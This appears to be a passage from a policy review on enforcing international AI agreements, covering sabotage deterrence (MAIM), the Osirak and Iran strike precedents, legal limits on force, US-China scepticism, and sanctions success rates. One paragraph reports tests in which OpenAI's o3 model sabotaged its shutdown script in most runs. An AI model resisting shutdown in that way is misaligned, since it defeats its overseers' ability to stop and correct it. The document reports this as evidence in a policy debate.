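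If the recursion proves too late a trigger, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use the inspections MAIM encourages to set earlier limits with wider safety margins. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Espionage could solve this problem, but only if it works well enough before any inspections begin.

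### Where the line is

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has nothing similar. A country could approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which would seem worth a war. Abecassis adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge the model's abilities from a distance.

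Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has indicated that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure. It has not specified how devastating the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show that a state had crossed the line.

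The analogy with attacks on power grids is weaker than it looks. Governments have no routine need to attack a grid, so they lose nothing by staying well clear of that line. AI companies improve their models all the time, and staying well clear of a vague limit would mean giving up profitable and mostly harmless work. Sabotage is also a poor way to communicate a limit if nobody knows who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since fear of losing the project can deter a state whoever the saboteur is. But a laboratory that suffers an unexplained failure may blame a fault or a criminal, and learn nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

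### Delay or defeat

Sabotage must also stop the project. Abecassis expects it would usually only slow a project down, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model and continue elsewhere. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy exercises Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but development continued at a slower pace. He admits this is a small sample.

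A delay might still be valuable. Finke cites an estimate that the American lead is about seven months, so a six-month setback would leave the two countries nearly level. But the saboteur would have to keep developing its own AI to benefit, and Delaney thinks attacking American projects while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation. And if the jump came from a method that needs little computing power, the owner could resume the work in a small facility that nobody else had identified.

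Researchers at RAND raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops voluntarily loses its AI programme, which is also what it loses if a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 units more to a state than stopping, and sabotage works 90% of the time. If failure leaves the state no worse off than stopping, an attempt is worth 10 units more than stopping on average. To deter the attempt, failure would have to leave the state about 11 units worse off than stopping. If dispersed or underground facilities cut the success rate of sabotage to 50%, that figure would rise to 100, as much as the state would gain from success. Imposing a loss that large would require punishment far beyond the AI project, which Abecassis considers much more likely to lead to war.

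Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined state, but argue that it would still help, because protecting a project takes resources away from research and early interventions would steer developers towards less provocative methods. A state that kept hardening its facilities and refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, which would make stronger action easier to justify. This is a reasonable case for slowing a race that lasts for years, but it is weaker for a sudden jump, when there may be no time for a series of warnings.

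### When the target has nuclear weapons

A country is more likely to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the rival cannot yet retaliate. Between the United States and China, that belief would be wrong from the start. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

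Limited sabotage is easier to threaten. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state losing the AI race might welcome an exchange of attacks on AI facilities, since its rival would lose more. To deter that state, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, and the losing state might not believe the threat if its own attack was small. Both sides could reason this way about each small step and still end up in a large conflict.

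A capability jump leaves less time for such judgements. If the rival fears that new AI systems will soon protect the leader from sabotage, it has to act on weak evidence or lose the chance. In Arnold's account, this fear could spread because each side suspects that the other is about to attack and so has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these pressures, and that open warnings and graduated steps make them less dangerous. They may well be right that an unmanaged race would be worse, but publicly promising to sabotage a project may also make it harder for a government to back down.

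Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney treats them as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. If a jump were unexpected enough to halve the first figure, the result would fall below 13%.

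Some analysts would rather make AI projects harder to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging attacks by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Making projects resilient conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike first, but it would also protect a country that had made a breakthrough and meant to exploit it.

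### From sabotage to a shared off switch

Barnett and Scher include MAIM in a broader scenario called Threat of Sabotage, in which fear of interference keeps every country's AI capabilities low. They are unsure whether this scenario would arise or last. It would require AI projects that rivals can see and sabotage, and breakout times long enough for rivals to respond. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough to let rival governments monitor projects. Sabotage might also stop working as countries learned from past attacks and improved their defences.

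Countries could strengthen this kind of deterrence by agreement. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over other members' territory, and the Washington Naval Treaty, under which navies scrapped existing ships. AI powers could similarly accept monitoring and dismantle some data centres to lengthen breakout times. Countries whose AI systems could already automate AI research might also have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify.

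With those changes, the arrangement would come close to the off switch that Barnett and Scher prefer. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means for countries to jointly halt dangerous AI development whenever they choose. The chip licences and shared hardware rules that Aarne and Petrie describe could form part of it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under Threat of Sabotage and low with an off switch followed by a halt. They also worry that mutual threats address only the rivalry between states. Two governments that no longer feared each other might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

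Hendrycks and Khoja want to move in a similar direction. They think deterrence would push rivals to accept verification, and doubt that wary states would agree to a halt nobody could enforce. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous the period of mutual threats would be. Abecassis would make it safer by moving the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other countries could monitor these more easily and would have longer to respond. This would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a limit on hardware could still miss a jump from a better algorithm.

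### Osirak and what followed

States have attacked each other's weapons programmes before. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, Israel sabotaged equipment for Osirak, a reactor that France supplied to Iraq, in 1979 and assassinated a leading scientist in the programme in 1980. Israel was not satisfied that these covert acts had removed the danger, and on 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the reactor.

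*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to reassess the strike, and found that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The political scientist Colin Kahl, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), likewise argued that Saddam Hussein devoted significantly more resources to nuclear weapons after the attack.

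Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, but Israel's strike is poor evidence that a single attack ends a programme. It delayed one route to a weapon somewhat, but made Iraq more determined and drove its work into secrecy. A country that lost an AI data centre might likewise move to smaller hidden sites and look for methods that need less computing power. Large-scale training is harder to conceal than Iraq's early weapons work, but a breakthrough in efficiency would narrow that difference.

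### Iran since June 2025

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The record since then is discouraging. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day campaign that June. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The inspectors still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

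Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By November 2026, its inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites and could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) say that could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. The attackers now have much less information about Iran's damaged programme than they had before the strikes. The lack of access does not prove that Iran is building a weapon, and Iran denies wanting one.

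The strikes did not settle the dispute, and neither had years of sanctions. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that military action was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* reports that a former American defence official told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal in the eight months between the two wars.

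The loss of inspections is the most troubling part of the record for MAIM. Its defenders hope that the threat of force will push rivals towards transparency. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Both campaigns followed IAEA findings. If a finding by AI inspectors could lead to an attack on a data centre, a government with something to hide would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and even an innocent one might hesitate to admit them.

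Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how the United States or China would react to an attack. In the closest precedent between those two countries, the Kennedy administration studied an attack on China's nuclear programme, but the Johnson administration decided against one shortly before China's first test in October 1964.

### Force as an enforcement step

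The UN Charter forbids states from using force unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Mueller distinguishes pre-emptive war, which responds to an imminent attack and may be legal, from preventive war, which responds to a more distant danger and is usually illegal. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The law is less settled on covert cyber operations with limited effects, since they may fall short of force and still violate another state's sovereignty.

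Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. Under current law, a state would struggle to show that training a model was an armed attack or the start of one. Even a clear breach of an AI agreement would not justify force, because international law does not permit countermeasures that involve force.

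An agreement could try to supply the missing consent. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Parties to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would consent to protective actions, including military strikes. Lawyers disagree about whether a state's advance consent to force still counts if the state withdraws it when an attack is imminent. A country outside the agreement would not have consented, so the parties would need the Security Council's authority or a convincing claim of self-defence.

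## The case that rivals cannot enforce an AI agreement

Governments that regard each other as rivals would have to agree to any sanctions clause, hardware lock or advance consent to the use of force. Many American security specialists expect them to refuse such terms, or to accept them and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that specialises in nuclear strategy.

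### A capability that inspectors can't count

Arms control treaties often count weapons and cap their number. That works for missiles, because inspectors can recognise one and it has few other uses. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI the same way, since AI is a general-purpose capability. One model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft phishing emails at noon and help design proteins in the evening, and an inspector would find the same inventory throughout. A country's strength in AI comes from computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg don't think inspections or ceilings can work for any of them. (By their own disclosure, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

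Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to comply less than the United States. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this expected evasion to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. Because China trails in leading models and hardware, they think it would gain from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

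AI's general-purpose nature is a good reason to doubt a ban on military uses, but a weaker reason to doubt a compute threshold, which applies whatever the system is for. Versailles is also a weak precedent. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the Allies lacked the will to enforce the treaty, so weapons that were easier to count would not have helped.

A slowdown favours the country that is behind if only the leader slows down. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, and China needs sixteen months to reach the United States' current level. If only the United States halves its speed, China catches up in sixteen months. So the claim that a slowdown helps China assumes that China would cheat without being stopped, or would catch up in a way the limits didn't cover.

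### Neither trust nor verification

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, said of China in September 2026, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the Cold War and added that China had already rejected a slowdown.

Washington did not trust Moscow either, so Sacks's argument depends on the second half of his sentence, which is too sweeping. Large data centres are much easier to find and watch than small hidden clusters or unpublished algorithms. Sacks is therefore closer to right about an agreement that has to catch every dangerous project than about one that covers only the largest.

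Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia arms control policy in the first Trump administration, and later led AI policy toward China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he too argues that China would be extremely unlikely to accept limits that stopped it from catching up, and unlikely to comply if it did accept them. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

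The United States and China have held only one official round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and by McGuire's account China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, told WVIA that the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). The meeting shows what China wanted to discuss, but it is weak evidence of how China would treat a signed agreement.

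### A deal between leaders

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He doesn't oppose the idea itself. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* had used his position to argue that China hawks will come to favour agreements with Beijing once they understand the risks of AI.

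The brothers instead expect a deal to come after an AI system that nobody controls kills people on a large scale. In Jeremie Harris's example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Trump then meets Xi and has to make sure that China stops, which Harris says today's verification technology can't confidently establish. The brothers want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready before such a disaster. Their conversation with Shapira covers espionage, laboratory security and offensive operations. When asked whether to get bombs ready for rogue data centres, Jeremie Harris replied that "certain things don't have to be said", and added that he disagreed on this with Yudkowsky, who had said them openly.

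Preparation matters more for some enforcement tools than for others. A government could announce sanctions within days of a disaster, but it would need years to install locks on most of the world's AI chips.

A deal between two presidents would not need the Senate's approval, but it would be easier to abandon than a treaty. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese observers already doubt that American promises last. They fear that Congress or a later administration would undo an AI agreement, and that China's concessions would then become evidence that it had failed to comply.

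### Containment by treaty

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior party (*MAD problem*, 2026). China's nineteenth-century "unequal treaties" have left officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second-tier status.

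Sceptics have a case because any rule about hardware favours one country, even if its wording is the same for both. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has about one-seventh of America's computing power. A freeze on new chips would preserve that ratio. Letting both countries double their stock would also preserve it, but the absolute gap would double. An equal ceiling at China's present level would close the gap, but the United States would have to shut down six-sevenths of its capacity.

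Enforcement would add to the imbalance, because technology sanctions would hurt China more than they would hurt America. China already faces many such restrictions, and an agreement could give more countries a legal reason to impose them.

Amodei's plan for pacing confirmed the suspicion. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* described it as a plan to widen the technology gap first and negotiate afterwards. In the same newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua, who says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in making this complaint, but Amodei did combine a slowdown with tighter controls on China. Sceptics in each country therefore think a slowdown would mainly benefit the other.

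According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that joint safety tests could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and Beijing would probably refuse any inspection that exposed model weights, training data and code. Inspectors could instead test models only from outside, but then they couldn't check much of what Sacks wants to verify.

China may still accept some limits. Center says that since 2024 more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, the leadership has spoken about them more openly, and several capable Chinese models have made the country more confident. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call that July for measures "to forestall loss of control". Such statements are easy to make, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year,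 according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

Some Chinese conditions are specific enough for the United States to meet. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants reciprocal exchanges and rejects compliance rules that the United States has defined alone. Before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. The United States could do that through domestic law, without having to trust China.

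### What the sceptics would do instead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, rented computing, software, designs and skilled people they need to keep up. They cite estimates that the American and allied hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. But they admit current controls leak. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services.

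The alternative, denying China computing power, requires much of what they say an agreement can't have. Washington has to know where chips are and who is using them, despite Chinese efforts to hide both. If it can do that well enough to hold a lead for ten years, it could probably also police a limit on large clusters. Denial does have one real advantage because it doesn't require China's consent.

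Racing also leaves the problem of losing control of AI unsolved. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow a shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important, but they also recommend building more capable ones sooner.

McGuire wants the United States to keep talking to China while widening its AI lead. He estimates that much tighter export controls could extend that lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then have a reason to negotiate, because even modest limits on American AI would make China safer. China would also be more likely to comply, because superior American systems could detect cheating and support reprisals. So McGuire thinks an agreement is unenforceable now but could become enforceable later. However,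 only the United States would be able to enforce it. China would have little leverage in the talks and less afterwards, so it would face the commitment problem as the weaker side. Global Times describes widening the lead first and reaching an agreement later as containment.

Others would strengthen defences, so that less depends on a rival's promises. Companies can use new models to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, thinks Washington should also develop countermeasures at home on matters where the two governments will never agree. Better defences would reduce the damage from a rival's capability jump in hacking, but a large enough jump could still defeat them.

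The most modest option is a set of narrow deals that each country would want to keep anyway. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six participants in unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. The officials gave only two of them better than even odds of productive talks:

- keeping nuclear risks under control, where the two presidents agreed in 2024 that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons
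- using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software

The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found both groups largely through his own contacts, so the poll shows little more than what some experienced people think. When he combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics also included chemical and biological threats and the risk from terrorists and other non-state groups.

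Such deals need no penalties as long as neither side gains by breaking them, but the details of a deal can give one side a reason to break it. The US and Chinese governments both want to keep terrorists from building biological weapons, but most Chinese models are free to download, and a rule against releasing dangerous ones would hurt China's strategy for winning customers abroad. Even a hotline works only if both sides answer it. When the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

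### When an imperfect agreement is worth signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends talking but signing no agreement, because verification is weak. It relies on two precedents. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which left the remaining members with fleets planned around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

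In both cases the treaty disadvantaged the United States less than this suggests. The American navy was still below its treaty limits in 1934, when Congress passed a law to build up to them, so budgets had limited its size as well. The Soviet programme was a grave violation of the 1972 biological weapons convention, but the United States had already renounced such weapons under Richard Nixon in 1969.

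A simple calculation shows what the inference leaves out. Let g be what a country gains from an agreement if the other side complies, h what it loses if the other side cheats, and c the chance of compliance, with gains and losses measured against having no agreement. Signing is worthwhile when

c × g > (1 − c) × h.

If a country would lose three times as much from being cheated as it would gain from its rival's compliance, it should sign only if it puts the chance of compliance above 75%. If it would lose only a quarter as much as it would gain, a chance above 20% is enough. A long pause in frontier development may resemble the first case, and an exchange of warnings about terrorists may resemble the second. Weak enforcement makes compliance less likely, but that alone doesn't determine whether the country should sign.

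Scholars of international law have argued for decades about how strongly agreements need to be enforced. In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states generally keep their treaties, partly because they negotiated terms that suited them. When states fall short, it is usually because the wording is vague, they lack capacity, or circumstances have changed since they signed. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored clarifying the rules, settling disputes and helping states comply. They considered sanctions costly and noted that governments seldom use them. Their position became known as the managerial view.

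Parts of it fit AI well. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies, and Kimmel notes that neither trusted the other to judge intent. A more precise rule would have prevented some of that dispute. Even in a centralised state, the national government may also be unable to make local governments comply. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government might shield a favoured AI company in the same way, and foreign sanctions would then punish the country for a decision its national government hadn't made.

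George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that compliance is often high because many treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called the amount of change a treaty requires its "depth". States can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it takes more punishment to deter them. High compliance with shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that deep ones would hold without enforcement.

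For a pause on frontier AI, Downs and his colleagues have the stronger argument. Chayes and Chayes themselves accepted that treaties affecting national security need stricter compliance than most. Years of success with a hotline, or with the nuclear pledge of 2024, would not be evidence that the same two governments would keep a burdensome limit on training. Kimmel hopes that information sharing could lead step by step to deeper cooperation, and it might, but enforcement would have to grow along with it.

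This reasoning doesn't justify refusing every agreement, because governments can choose an agreement's depth to suit the enforcement they have. In the earlier worked example, the expected penalty after a capability jump was only about 4, which is enough to deter a violation worth 3 to the violator but not one worth 30. Michael Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, gives similar advice for nuclear weapons. He wants a new treaty with Russia to concentrate on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. He judges that New START largely worked for years between two governments that deeply distrusted each other, before Russia suspended its participation.

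An agreement's depth also depends on what a government already wants. A limit on training is much shallower for a leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone than for one who thinks it would bring victory. This may be why so many sceptics expect progress only after a disaster. McGuire points out that US-Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that the two countries signed a hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of it.

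That treaty also avoided part of the problem Iklé had raised in 1961. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect. An AI agreement on the same pattern would limit the largest data centres but not research on better methods, which could still produce a sudden capability jump.

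## What sanctions have achieved against weapons programmes and chip buyers

To enforce an AI agreement, sanctions would have to change a determined government's conduct, probably within months. Researchers report that sanctions succeed anywhere from 4% to 56% of the time. The range is wide mainly because they define success differently, and because some include threatened sanctions while others mostly leave them out.

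### Counting successes

The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the first large count of how often sanctions succeed in 1985. They give each case two marks out of four, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case is a success if the two marks multiply to nine or more, so sanctions that contributed substantially to a partial result still qualify. In their 1990 edition, they counted 40 successes in 115 cases. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, draws on 174 case studies. Hufbauer reports in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that by 2014 the data covered 224 episodes and the success rate was still about a third.

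The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997), he argues that direct or indirect force settled 18 of the others. In eight more, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession demanded. Six did not qualify as economic sanctions, and three were indeterminate.

Much of this dispute is about whether to credit sanctions for results that military pressure helped produce. Hufbauer and his co-authors count such cases as successes, whereas Pape asks what sanctions achieve by themselves. His question is more relevant if the violator is the United States or China, since nobody could credibly back up an embargo on either with an invasion. The more generous count may be a fair guide to what the two countries could achieve together against a smaller one.

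Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed. If a threat is frightening enough, the target gives in before sanctions are imposed, and the case may never be recorded. To capture such cases, *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) also counts threats found in news archives. It lists 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat.

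| Count | Period | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 1914–1990 | Goals at least partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 40 of 115 (about a third) |
| Pape's recoding | 1914–1990 | The target conceded, and neither force nor another cause explains it better | 5 of 115 (4%) |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1945–2005 | The target gave in, wholly or partly | 27%, or 37.5% of cases with a known outcome |
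| Morgan and colleagues, broad | 1945–2005 | As above, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41%, or 56% of cases with a known outcome |

Of the 1,412 cases, 576 were successes on the broad definition, and 262 of those came before anyone imposed a sanction. A study limited to imposed sanctions would therefore miss 45% of the successes. If every unknown outcome counts as a failure, threats that were never carried out succeeded in 46% of cases and imposed sanctions in 37%. But nearly half of the cases were purely trade disputes, which are a poor guide to how a government behaves when it thinks its security is at stake.

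Even this dataset leaves out the kind of threat an AI agreement would depend on. The United States has long threatened by law to sanction any country that starts testing nuclear weapons. Morgan and colleagues count a standing threat like this only when a particular country defies it, because treating every country that has never tested a bomb as a success would vastly overstate what threats achieve. The rule is sensible, but it means their success rates don't measure how many governments a standing threat deters.

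*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the largest recent dataset, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Among sanctions meant to defend human rights, the most common aim, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 15% ended in failure, and 40% were still in force. These verdicts come from the public statements of the governments that imposed the sanctions, which is a weakness because those governments have an interest in claiming success.

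Researchers agree much more about the economic damage sanctions do. *From imposition to lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) estimates that trade sanctions cut trade between the two sides by more than half on average. Political concessions don't reliably follow. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect that sanctions would force it out within a year. By 2022, Felbermayr and colleagues write, almost all scholars expected sanctions to hurt Russia's economy without getting its army out of Ukraine.

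Sanctions can still be useful if they make a policy harder to carry out. In *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, Peez (2026) judges that sanctions have a poor record of coercing governments into changing their policies, but a better, less visible record of constraining their ability to pursue them. Russia has kept fighting under sanctions, but probably less effectively than it would have without them. For an AI agreement, constraint might be enough if it kept a violator from finishing its project before others could respond.

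### Years against months

In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.5. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between countries previously on cordial terms and 18% of cases between antagonists, and most of the latter also involved military force or the threat of it. Hufbauer notes that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have never been amenable to Western sanctions.

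These figures suggest that few sanctions would succeed within seven months, the estimated American lead in AI. As a rough calculation, suppose that sanctions which eventually succeed do so at a constant rate, with an average wait of 4.4 years. About one in eight of these would succeed within seven months. If only 18% of sanctions against an antagonist ever succeed, the chance of success within seven months is about 2%. Deterrence only requires the target to expect serious harm, and economic harm comes sooner than a change of policy. Even so, the 0.3 chance of a timely penalty in the earlier worked example looks high.

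The data on threats are more encouraging about speed. About half of the cases that Morgan and colleagues could date ended within a year, and three-quarters within 2.7 years. But these figures include trade disputes and cases in which the threatening government lost interest.

Hufbauer advises governments to impose harsh sanctions at the start, because tightening them slowly gives the target time to rally its public. That conflicts with beginning with mild, easily reversed measures and escalating only if a violation continues. A mild first step limits the harm if the accusation is false, but it uses up time.

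He also doubts that large coalitions help, because members dilute the measures to reach agreement. But Morgan and colleagues found that, on the strict definition, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. Both findings may be right if success depends on whether the coalition includes the target's alternative trading partners. China and India bought much of the oil that Russia could no longer sell to the West, whereas few countries could supply banned AI chips.

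### Pressure before the bomb

The best evidence on standing threats of sanctions comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied the period since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat credible by writing sanctions on nuclear programmes into law. He found that sanctions deterred states from starting programmes but were ineffective at halting those already under way. He argues that leaders of states that depend heavily on American trade or protection anticipate sanctions and decide not to start. Only regimes insulated from American pressure go ahead, and they are the least likely to yield when sanctioned.

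South Korea and Taiwan fit this account. Both depended on the United States for their defence, and neither had a bomb. Hufbauer credits the mere threat of sanctions with ending their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Similar leverage over China is hard to imagine, because China doesn't rely on American protection.

Libya gave in much more slowly. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999 after Libya surrendered two men for trial, but most American sanctions remained. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network, but was still far from making a nuclear weapon.

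How much credit sanctions deserve for Libya giving up its weapons programmes is disputed. Talks about the weapons began in March 2003, just as the United States was invading Iraq, and Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts that October. This final stage took only nine months, but it followed more than a decade of isolation. Eight years later NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons, which is another example of the commitment problem.

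### Iran's long record

Iran is the fullest test of sanctions against a programme that has not yet produced a weapon. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in August 2002, as *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts. The Security Council first imposed sanctions 52 months later, in December 2006. Much harsher measures followed in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and cut Iranian banks off from the main international payment-messaging system. Iran signed an interim deal in November 2013 and the full one in July 2015, nearly thirteen years after the exposure. By then the number of Iranian centrifuges had grown from fewer than 200 to about 19,000.

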